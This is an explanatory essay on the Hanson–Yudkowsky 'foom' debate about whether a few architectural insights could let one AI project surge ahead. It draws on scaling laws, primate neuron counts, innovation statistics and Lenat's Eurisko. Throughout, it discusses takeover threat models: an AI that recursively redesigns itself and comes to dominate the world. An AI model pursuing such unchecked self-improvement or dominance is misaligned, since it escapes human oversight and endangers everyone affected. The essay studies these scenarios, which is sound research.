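# Are architectural insights for AI scarce or abundant, and how quickly can they be found?

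## What is an architectural insight, and what did Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, also known as the AI-foom debate, is about how artificial intelligence progresses. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They disagree about whether a few powerful ideas for building a thinking machine remain undiscovered, or whether machines improve mostly through accumulated knowledge, better hardware and many small steps. If a few ideas can transform what a machine can do, the group that finds them first could pull far ahead of everyone else. If not, AI projects should advance more or less together, as firms in most industries do.

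Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, from June to December 2008. In June 2011 they debated it in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favored the motion by 45 to 40 beforehand and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, a result Hanson discounted because contrarians usually win such debates. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and a transcript of the live debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up much of Hanson's side.

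"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI system's capability, far beyond everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his original timescale of weeks or hours rather than years, though he also wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. He and Hanson disagree about whether the rise would be local. Hanson accepts that smart machines could make the whole world economy grow much faster, but he doubts that one project could do it alone.

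### The scenario and the two positions

Days after the Jane Street event, Hanson wrote in a blog post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, that the dispute came down to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are into the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. Architecture means the general design by which a system learns and computes. Hanson contrasts it with content, his word for accumulated knowledge and skills, such as a bigger library of chess openings. An architectural insight is an idea that improves the general design across many tasks, such as a better way for a program to use its memory.

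He then spelled out what would have to happen if many such insights existed:

1. AI research reaches a pivotal level of development with many powerful insights still unfound. Ordinary humans cannot use them, because each one requires a restructured brain.
2. One team discovers a powerful insight and builds an AI that embodies it.
3. That AI searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other research teams put together, even though those teams share their results.
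4. It finds another insight, restructures itself, and repeats the process until it is fantastically good at thinking in general. (A single insight of enough power would get it there in one jump.)
5. It learns specific knowledge so quickly that, having started with almost none, it knows more than the rest of the world after a few weeks.

The ordinary advantages of computers over brains, such as speed and editable code, do not help this team, since every rival has them too. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson adds the condition that the team must keep its set of insights secret for long enough (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

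Hanson thought all this possible but unlikely. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, and thinks most of their ability will come from content and computing power, with only a minor part from general design. At Jane Street he compared a mind to a city. Somebody could build a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's appeal comes from the thousands of particular things that have accumulated in it.

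Yudkowsky preferred to compare intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function. In a 2008 list of his positions, included in his book with Hanson, he says that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. On this view, intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and knowing many things comes afterwards. His model example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with rules for updating beliefs about all of them when evidence arrives. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team adds some new deep insights to what others have published and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

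Yudkowsky estimated at Jane Street that "probably about ten more" insights were needed, definitely not one and not a thousand. He took Judea Pearl's work on probability and causality as a unit, looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and asked how many more ideas of that size it would take to fill the gaps. He admitted that this was intuition. A few minutes later Hanson objected that a box in a basement would need a whole series of powerful insights to beat the world, and Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two". The first figure was his estimate of what humanity still had to learn before anyone could build such a machine, while the second was how many architectural advantages the winning machine would need over its competition. He supported the second with the case of humans outcompeting every other species.

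### Number, size and cost

"Are architectural insights scarce or abundant?" is a poor question for comparing Hanson and Yudkowsky because it combines how many insights are left, how large each one is, and how much effort it takes to find one. Either man could give either answer. Yudkowsky thinks only about ten remain, which suggests scarcity, but he, unlike Hanson, expects insights to transform the world. Hanson calls powerful insights "quite rare" and thinks small improvements are plentiful.

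How far Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the number of architectural insights depends on what counts as one. Yudkowsky's ten insights are all large. Hanson told him at Jane Street that if the useful stuff in a head came as a million little pieces, he would call most of it content, whatever Yudkowsky called it. So a long run of small design changes would support Hanson's picture even if every one of them altered the architecture.

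Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve and how much each insight would improve it. In December 2008, Hanson supposed there were twenty deep insights, each of which made a system twice as effective. Together they would make it about a million times as effective (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), which he thought "nowhere near enough". He estimated that an unimportant AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, measured by something like economic output, before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that was too high. He guessed that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson's twenty doublings, about six orders of magnitude, would just reach the top of that two-to-six range.

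In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky insisted that whether compact insights exist, and whether people are likely to obtain them in reasonable time and by how large a group, are "very different questions". Three days later Hanson granted much of the first. He wrote that evolution is a clumsy designer, so there probably are substantial architectural improvements to find, but that this doesn't show how easy it would be to find a large number of them quickly. He remembered endless permutations of a few recycled concepts from his own years in the field. Yudkowsky thought finding the insights depended more on talent and method than on headcount, and his approach was to find bright enough researchers and leave them alone with the problem. He also said that nobody could know how hard the problem would be once it stopped being confusing, so his view on how hard the insights would be to find was less definite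 than his view on their size.

He did not think insight was strictly necessary, either. He wrote that simulating evolution would eventually produce a mind, although it might take a computer the size of the Moon. On that account, an insight's value is the amount of calculation it saves. Machine learning researchers have since turned much the same idea into a unit of measurement.

### How researchers measure an improvement

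Most leading AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts with random parameters. At each point in a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The loss measures how wrong the model was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a single word, the loss is 1.39 if the model gave that word a probability of one in four, and 0.69 if it gave one in two. The training program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, changes all the parameters slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch of text. After many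 rounds, the parameters hold what Hanson would call content. The architecture is the pattern of the arithmetic, which people chose before training.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) approximates training compute as proportional to the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps, so a model twice as large that trains for twice as many steps costs about four times as much. More compute reliably lowers the loss, along a fitted curve that the field calls a scaling law. A common form is

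L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set the floor at 1.9 in their experiments with small language models and fitted a curve of this kind to what remained. The curves are flat. If α were 0.05, to take a round number, ten times the compute would remove only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor.

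Different architectures have different curves. The leading language architecture before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads a text step by step and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it can use a name from the first page on the tenth only if that memory still holds it. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions through a process called attention. The network calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one and takes a weighted mixture of them. During training, it can also process all the positions at once, which suits modern chips.

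Researchers compare two such designs using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and a new design needs 1 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a team that adopts the new design and keeps its budget has, in effect, three times as much compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That figure includes all improvements in method, not only architectural ones.

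A large gain on this measure can be limited to a narrow set of tasks, whereas an architectural insight in Hanson's sense has to help with tasks in general. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, where they applied it to techniques added after the main training run. They found that teaching a model to follow instructions improved its instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but gave no improvement on many other language tests. A gain of 2 also does not make a system "twice as effective" in the sense of Hanson's twenty doublings, because doubling compute reduces loss only slightly when the scaling curve is flat.

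The gain can also depend on how much compute a team has. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. One small experiment is enough to measure f if it is constant, but if f grows with compute, small experiments understate the gain at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method whose gain is a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. An insight like this has no single size, and a laboratory with little compute could test it and see nothing remarkable.

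### A thousandfold gain, divided three ways

Suppose that improvements equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in compute are still to come, and that their gains multiply (though Gundlach and colleagues found that real gains often overlap). Two insights of about 32-fold each would supply the whole amount (32 × 32 ≈ 1,000), as would ten insights that each double efficiency (2¹⁰ = 1,024) or about 694 improvements of 1 percent each (ln 1,000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694). The prospects for a lone leader would differ greatly among these three cases.

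A crude model shows how different. Two equally good teams work in complete secrecy, and a coin toss decides which of them gets each insight. When all the insights are out, the lead of the luckier team looks like this:

| Size of each insight | Number of insights | Lead of the luckier team |
|---|---|---|
| About 32-fold | 2 | None half the time, 1,000-fold half the time |
| 2-fold | 10 | Typically 4-fold; 16-fold or more about one time in three |
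| 1 percent | About 694 | Typically 20 percent; 2-fold less than one time in a hundred |

When there are hundreds of small insights, teams' luck in finding them averages out. Hanson argued at Jane Street that a team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty that it lacks, so its overall advantage stays small. If only one insight matters, one team is much more likely to have it while the others do not.

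Real teams also leak ideas. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where employees take what they know with them when they change firms. If everyone shares improvements of 1 percent a day, the whole field gets about 38 times better in a year and nobody leads. Yudkowsky answered that organizations willing to pay for secrecy can have it, and named the US National Security Agency. An audience member said that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast, interlinked body of knowledge, which is a problem for any lead that rests on one. Hanson replied, "But when?" The timing matters because a month's lead may be harmless in a slow field but decisive in one where an AI is already rebuilding itself.

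Even small insights can therefore give one team a large lead if they are easy enough for it to find. About 231 unshared improvements of 1 percent each compound to a tenfold lead, and one team could accumulate that many if it searched far faster than everyone else, for instance because its AI did the searching. Another questioner at Jane Street asked whether a long series of improvements would soon look like one or two big jumps if each improvement made the next one easier. Hanson said it depends on how many people are contributing, since a large community sharing its results should outpace a team working alone in a basement.

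The multiplication may be the wrong model. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a telephone number, where dialing 90 percent of the digits correctly does not get you 90 percent of the person. If a mind works like that, the last missing insight adds far more than the earlier ones, even if it is no deeper. Hanson accepted this logic for computer emulations of human brains. An emulation would be useless while it almost worked and as good as a person once it did, so the team that supplied the final piece might gain a large and sudden lead. He saw no reason to expect such a threshold in AI architecture.

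## Do human brains show that a small change of architecture can matter greatly?

Yudkowsky thought that minds had already crossed one such threshold, on the way from apes to people. In the Jane Street transcript that he and Hanson published, he dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, though some are smaller, yet they take no part in science or the economy. He called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". If such a small change to a brain had such a large effect, a small change to a machine might too.

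He added several other arguments from human minds, and Hanson answered them one by one in *Debating Yudkowsky*.

### IQ, errors and science

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which IQ tests estimate, accounts for much of this correlation. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that intelligence is one thing that a designer could improve. He guessed that a trading firm would slip in the rankings if it hired people with IQs thirty points lower and taught them the same jobs. Hanson replied that the correlation could arise without any difference in design. People who are clever in one way may marry people who are clever in another, so that their children inherit both talents. Skill at one task may help with others. Or some brains may have a better supply of some chemical resource that all mental work uses.

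Yudkowsky's argument from biology supports Hanson here. He pointed out that in a species that reproduces sexually, complex mental machinery can't be limited to some members. If it required ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Healthy people therefore share one architecture, whatever their IQ, and the differences between them show what tuning a fixed design can do. Yudkowsky called the common factor "pretty weak evidence".

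Yudkowsky next argued that people reason badly. In one version of the Wason selection task, four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number has a vowel on its back. Most get it wrong. The answer is the 4 and the K, because an even number behind the K would break the rule. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain is a poor design with plenty of room for improvement. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it isn't clear these errors hurt people much in ordinary decisions. Cheaper computing will let future minds reason more accurately, but every team can buy it. The errors are decent evidence that a mind could reason better than humans do, which Hanson never denied, but they don't show whether that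 improvement would take one idea or ten thousand.

Yudkowsky's best example of a compact idea with enormous reach was science. Chemists and biologists adopted the same experimental method, then developed specialized skills much faster than earlier civilizations had. Hanson replied that people had probably tried similar things many times before, in communities too small to sustain them, and that science took off once enough people could communicate. It required no change to anyone's brain. Science does suggest that a general method of learning can help in every field, but its support for Yudkowsky is limited. It spread because anyone with an ordinary brain could copy it, whereas the foom scenario, as Hanson describes it, requires insights that ordinary brains can't use.

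### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees' inability to copy science was strong evidence that architecture matters. He cited Kanzi, an ape who as an infant picked up human skills that researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi amazed people but never became a scientist. Hanson attributed this to temperament. He argued that humans have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and that many of the others refuse orders they are clever enough to understand. A chimpanzee might do a job well for a couple of hours, then smash everything one day the next week.

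Unwillingness to help may be part of why chimpanzees don't do human jobs. *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of Michael Tomasello's *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition*, describes experiments in which a seemingly incompetent researcher needs help. Very young children help eagerly, while apes help only for food. But unwillingness is a better explanation for why chimpanzees don't wash laboratory glassware than for why they don't do research. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson talked about less demanding laboratory jobs. He gave a better reply in writing, where he argued that people with low IQs can't work at the top of human society either, and that there is no reason to think they lack a special piece of architecture.

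Hanson himself attributes human dominance to culture. Chimpanzees have some, but he thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language let humans pass on ideas more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they learned.

A toy calculation shows how transmission alone could produce such a threshold. Suppose two groups each invent ten new techniques per generation, and each passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the first group passes on 60 percent, its stock levels off at 25 techniques, because by then each generation forgets as many as it invents. If the second passes on 99 percent, its stock levels off at 1,000.

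On this account, humans displaced their rivals completely because the rivals couldn't copy them, not because their first advantage was so large. Useful genes don't cross between species, and chimpanzees couldn't learn the culture. Farmers didn't displace their rivals completely. Hanson reckons that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory and half from neighbors who imitated or interbred with them. He expects AI teams to resemble the farmers, since they can learn from one another. Yudkowsky objected that a person can't install an improved brain algorithm. That's true, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question, which was why a rival AI couldn't install one.

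Hanson also argued from the timing. Whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population, but it made that capacity grow at least a hundred times faster, by his estimate. If the capacity doubled every million years instead of every hundred million, the difference would be negligible after a century, but after ten million years it would have grown about a thousandfold instead of by 7 percent. Hanson saw the same pattern in farming and industry, and inferred that all three changes were mainly better ways to spread innovations. If a new brain design had made each individual far more capable, he would expect an immediate jump in the population they could support.

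The inference is weaker than it looks, because a brain that learned faster would also show its advantage first as faster growth, and Yudkowsky expects a better architecture to learn fast. The timing is still evidence against a design that makes a lone individual powerful soon after birth, because early humans needed very many generations of other people's discoveries before they accomplished much with their brains.

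Hanson granted that some architectural change might have made culture possible, but asked, "How many more things are there like that?" Yudkowsky takes up this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on the returns to improving minds. He agrees that hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) crossed thresholds that nobody can cross twice, but doubts that a species this young is already 99 percent of the way over them, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. People pass on skills slowly and badly through words, whereas AIs might copy them directly. In the toy calculation, raising the share passed on from 99 to 99.9 percent would multiply the stock by ten again.

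He also offers a counterargument to his own view. A thousand individuals who share 1 percent of their thinking could outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share all of it might still lose to a hundred million who share 1 percent. Most of the benefit may come from starting to share, after which the size of the community may matter more. The second comparison is close to Hanson's picture of a lone AI against the world.

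### More neurons, or a new design?

Comparing brain anatomy can distinguish between some of these explanations. If human abilities come from a new architecture, human brains might be organized in a conspicuously different way from those of other primates, whereas if they come from more of the same architecture, a human brain should look like an enlarged ape brain.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by breaking brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that carry a protein typical of neurons, and counting a sample. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) concludes that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* also reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of those neurons in the cortex,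 the brain's folded outer layer.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 86 billion | About 16 billion |
| Gorilla | About 33 billion | About 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | About 257 billion | About 5.6 billion |

The ape totals and the elephant's cortical count come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the other cortical counts come from Herculano-Houzel's remarks on *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016). *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. So a large total isn't enough, and the location of the neurons matters too. But humans and chimpanzees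 share the primate arrangement of neurons, and humans have roughly three times as many.

These numbers are imprecise. The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample like this can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, while another laboratory's count of five women's brains averaged 67 billion. Counts for the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Still, any total in Goriely's range is between two and four times the chimpanzee estimate.

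Anatomists disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead used for planning, is disproportionately large in humans. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* found that the region's share of neurons is no larger in humans than other primates' proportions would predict. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites much older measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who put the region at nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Both could be right, since a region can take up more tissue without holding a larger share of the neurons. Even by Brodmann's figures, evolution enlarged a region that chimpanzees also have.

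The neuron counts suggest that the human brain has more of the same architecture rather than a conspicuously new one. They can't rule out a subtle change, because they don't show how the neurons are connected. Similarly, an LSTM and a transformer can have the same number of parameters despite having different architectures. It is also uncertain whether the number of neurons explains ability. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence as ambiguous even among primates.

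Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference must be algorithmic. He argues that if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly. But neurons need a lot of energy, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains the great apes. The delay may therefore have been due to a lack of food rather than the lack of an algorithm. In that case, the nearest equivalent in AI is a larger computing budget, which would help a rich team but is not an architectural insight.

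### Children and apes

Adults have had decades of culture, so psychologists compare apes with small children. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes the 2007 study by Herrmann and colleagues that started much of this work. They gave the same tests to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees averaging ten years old, and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children clearly beat both ape species on social ones. This is roughly what Hanson would predict, since one might expect a much better general-purpose reasoner to help humans with both kinds of problem.

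But the tests may be too coarse to detect an individual advantage. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, got results largely comparable to those of apes. A tie between apes and children on the same tests therefore can't establish much. Children of two and a half are also far from fully developed, so a tie at that age doesn't rule out a large individual advantage in adults.

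Tool use shows the effect of culture more directly. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* found that, without a demonstration, children invent techniques that wild great apes use. It attributes the far greater range of human tools to imitation and teaching, which let people accumulate improvements that none of them could have invented alone, and it describes the evidence that great apes do either as weak. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* explains part of the difference. Apes who watch a tool in use seem to attend to the result, while children also copy the actions. Copying the actions preserves steps whose purpose the learner doesn't yet understand. The article also notes that children are better than chimpanzees at dropping a learned solution for a more efficient one, which looks like an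 advantage in individual problem-solving.

The human talent for culture could come from something other than how the brain reasons. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that it begins with the helplessness of infants. A young chimpanzee can wander off and explore, but a human baby can't, so it spends its first year watching the people who care for it. On this view, a change in the timing of growth could change what an infant learns without improving how it learns.

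Culture and better brains probably also drove each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. This fits the idea that a species whose members have more to learn from each other also evolves to be individually cleverer, though two species are a small sample. If the same happened to human ancestors, Hanson's claim that culture was essential and Yudkowsky's claim that individual minds improved are both right.

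### Did improvement get harder?

Yudkowsky also argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that progress over the whole course of hominid evolution shows no sign of slowing, as it should have if each improvement to a brain were much harder to find than the last. *Homo sapiens* followed *Homo erectus* after about 1.8 million years, compared with the 3.2 million he allows for the previous step, and brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

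He also argues from the brain's energy use. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20, and extra thinking were of little value, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have intensified, so that each gain took much more selection pressure. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did intensify, but argues that a mutation with a tiny benefit usually dies out however strong the general pressure, so the benefit of each step can't have collapsed. However, he can show only that the benefit in surviving offspring stayed high. A slightly cleverer hominid might have had many more children because mates preferred cleverness, as he concedes, or because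 there was now more culture to learn, and neither would help an AI trying to redesign itself.

He also considers whether humans underestimate how unlikely their evolution was, since nobody lives on the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. If evolution had to pass several extremely unlikely steps, those steps should be spread about evenly over the history of the planets where it succeeded. The interval from apelike ancestors to humans is probably too short to have included one of them, which supports his view that this last stretch was fairly easy for evolution.

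### Evolution's pace and an engineer's

The brain learns from far less data than AI models do, which may be a sign that better designs exist. But its history doesn't tell us how quickly engineers would find them, because natural selection is a very slow way to search. Yudkowsky explains that a new mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage therefore disappears about 94 percent of the time. Otherwise it needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, which for humans is around 20,000 years. Each intermediate step must also be useful, which is why evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel. An engineer can plan a whole wheel before any part of it is useful, and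 can add an improvement to the next design the same day.

So the millions of years between apes and people don't mean that engineers would need even a century, but they don't mean that engineers will be quick, either. Evolution started with a working ape brain and tested changes in whole animals, across a whole population at once. AI researchers had no such brain to modify, and they have to pay for every trial.

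Yudkowsky expects any improvement to be easier for engineers than for evolution, but he admits that the relative difficulty of the steps could differ. He would be astonished if it took eighty years to build an AI on the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because *erectus* already had most of the human brain. If that happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched *erectus* without building anything like it, much as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. AI researchers have mostly worked that way, so the short distance from *erectus* to *sapiens* is a poor guide to how long their own last steps will take.

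## Do innovations usually come as many small steps?

Hanson prefers to judge AI by the history of human invention, which offers far more cases than the evolution of minds. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he says the literature on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, though he names no studies. He argues that more useful or widely applicable ideas are rarer and usually need many small supporting innovations. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an idea that improved all of it at once would be an extreme exception. Hanson adds that innovations come from many kinds of users and builders, so he expects a large community to outpace a lone team.

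At Jane Street, Hanson gave the example of locomotives, which became faster and more efficient through many small steps. His most detailed case, in the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his group showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few insights could put a team far ahead of the world, they should have done so for Engelbart's team. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because he would still have lacked the "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users accumulates.

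Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of his team's output fed back into its ability to invent. A computer mouse makes a researcher's work easier but doesn't change the researcher's brain. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that locomotives improved by small steps, and he expects a superintelligence to do so too, but only after some very large insights at the start. In farming, for example, somebody first had the idea of growing plants, and then people learned to grow each crop. Almost all farming innovations would count as small, but the small ones all depended on that first idea.

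He also said that the history of technology is full of teams that got far ahead of their rivals. Hanson replied that those teams got ahead on something narrow, whereas a foom requires a lead in mental capacity as a whole. He compared "intelligence" to "betterness", which names a vast range of things people care about. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later version of this view, that most of the value in tools lies in specific tools and that intelligence consists of many tools that aren't fully general. Yudkowsky considers intelligence a single technology, and so thinks one team could well get far ahead on it.

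### How unequal are inventions?

Small innovations can outnumber large ones and still supply only a minor part of the value. This can happen when the sizes of innovations follow a Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the fraction larger than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest size and a is a constant called the exponent. For every hundred innovations above a given size, 25 are more than twice that size if a is 2, and about 47 if a is 1.1. If a is greater than 1, the largest innovations, making up a fraction p of the total number, account for a share p^(1−1/a) of the total value.

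| Exponent a | Share of the top 10 percent | Share of the top 1 percent | Share of the top 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

If innovations follow a power law, whether most of their value comes from small ones depends on the exponent, a. If a is 2, Hanson is right that it does, since the smallest 99 percent of innovations supply 90 percent of the value. If a is 1.1, the largest 0.1 percent supply more than half. The largest tenth and all the rest contribute equally when a is about 1.43.

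Returns to inventions are very unequal. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10 percent of each sample captured between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns. Scherer describes eight such samples, with returns measured as profits, royalties or market value. One consists of 98 drugs that came onto the US market in the 1970s, so its top tenth is about ten drugs. If returns followed a Pareto distribution, these shares would correspond to exponents between about 1.47 and 1.03, and the top 1 percent would capture between 23 and 86 percent of the returns.

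The Pareto curve probably overstates the share held by the very top. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997) asked owners of German patents what their patents were worth. The patents had been applied for in 1977 and kept in force for the full term. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, fitted better than a Pareto. If lognormal curves also describe the samples with top-tenth shares of 48 and 93 percent, the top 1 percent would hold about 14 and 67 percent of the total, which is still a lot for one invention in a hundred. So for patents and drugs, the evidence is against Hanson's summary, or at best neutral at the low end of the range.

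His claim may still hold for innovation in general. Most of the small improvements he has in mind, such as a mechanic's adjustment to a locomotive, never become patents, and patents that lapse early aren't in the full-term sample. The owner of a successful drug also collects the value of many earlier discoveries that made it possible. But the data also err in the other direction, because the most general ideas, such as calculus, often earn their inventors very little. Sales and patent values are also poor measures of scope, since a drug can be worth a thousand times as much as another and treat only one disease.

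This inequality weakens Hanson's argument that luck averages out between teams. Scherer and Harhoff found returns so unequal that even investing in a large number of projects can't remove much of the risk. Two equally good AI teams could therefore make the same number of discoveries, but one could end up far ahead because one of its discoveries was much more valuable than the rest.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2018 in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. He wrote that one project could jump far ahead if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning that it arrived in fewer and larger packages than progress elsewhere. He proposed using citations to test whether it was. He cited an article in *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that most disciplines then fell on the same curve, close to a lognormal. He argued that if machine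 learning were lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more unequal, but he expected that they weren't. He admitted the test would fail if citations reflected only a paper's rank within its field and not the size of the advance, and he thought data on patent values would be more relevant.

Rice, in notes on the debate, asks why a foom would need unusual lumpiness when power laws are already lumpy. This is a good objection to the citation test, which can show only whether AI's lumpiness is typical. But typical lumpiness hasn't let one firm take over the drug industry. A very successful drug makes its owner rich without making the owner's chemists many times better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky's scenario needs both a large first discovery and strong feedback from one discovery to the next.

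One reader of Hanson's post brought up the atomic bomb, which Hanson lists as an exception. Many improvements led to the bomb, but none increased the yield of a nuclear device until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. So a large jump in performance doesn't require a large insight, and the value of each step depends on which others have already been made. For AI, measurements of how much each new method improved language models are more direct evidence than patents or the atomic bomb.

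### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson also argued from the career of Douglas Lenat, who wrote the AI program that Yudkowsky most admired. For his doctorate, Lenat built a program that looked for mathematical ideas by following heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next. Yuxi Liu, who researched the history of Lenat's projects in archives, reports that such programs made promising discoveries at first and then stalled as they exhausted their initial rules. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify itself. In 1981 he used it to study a game in which players spend an imaginary trillion dollars on a fleet of warships. It won tournaments with unconventional tactics, but then it slowed down too.

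Eurisko was a small trial of the foom idea. It had an elegant architecture and could improve itself, but the improvements didn't keep coming. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat decided that Eurisko knew too little. Hanson found this plausible, and told Yudkowsky that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. That lesson was that architecture is overrated and AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people should write knowledge into them by hand until they can ask questions, read and learn for themselves. Both diagnoses fit the slowdown, and the weak computers of the time may have contributed to it.

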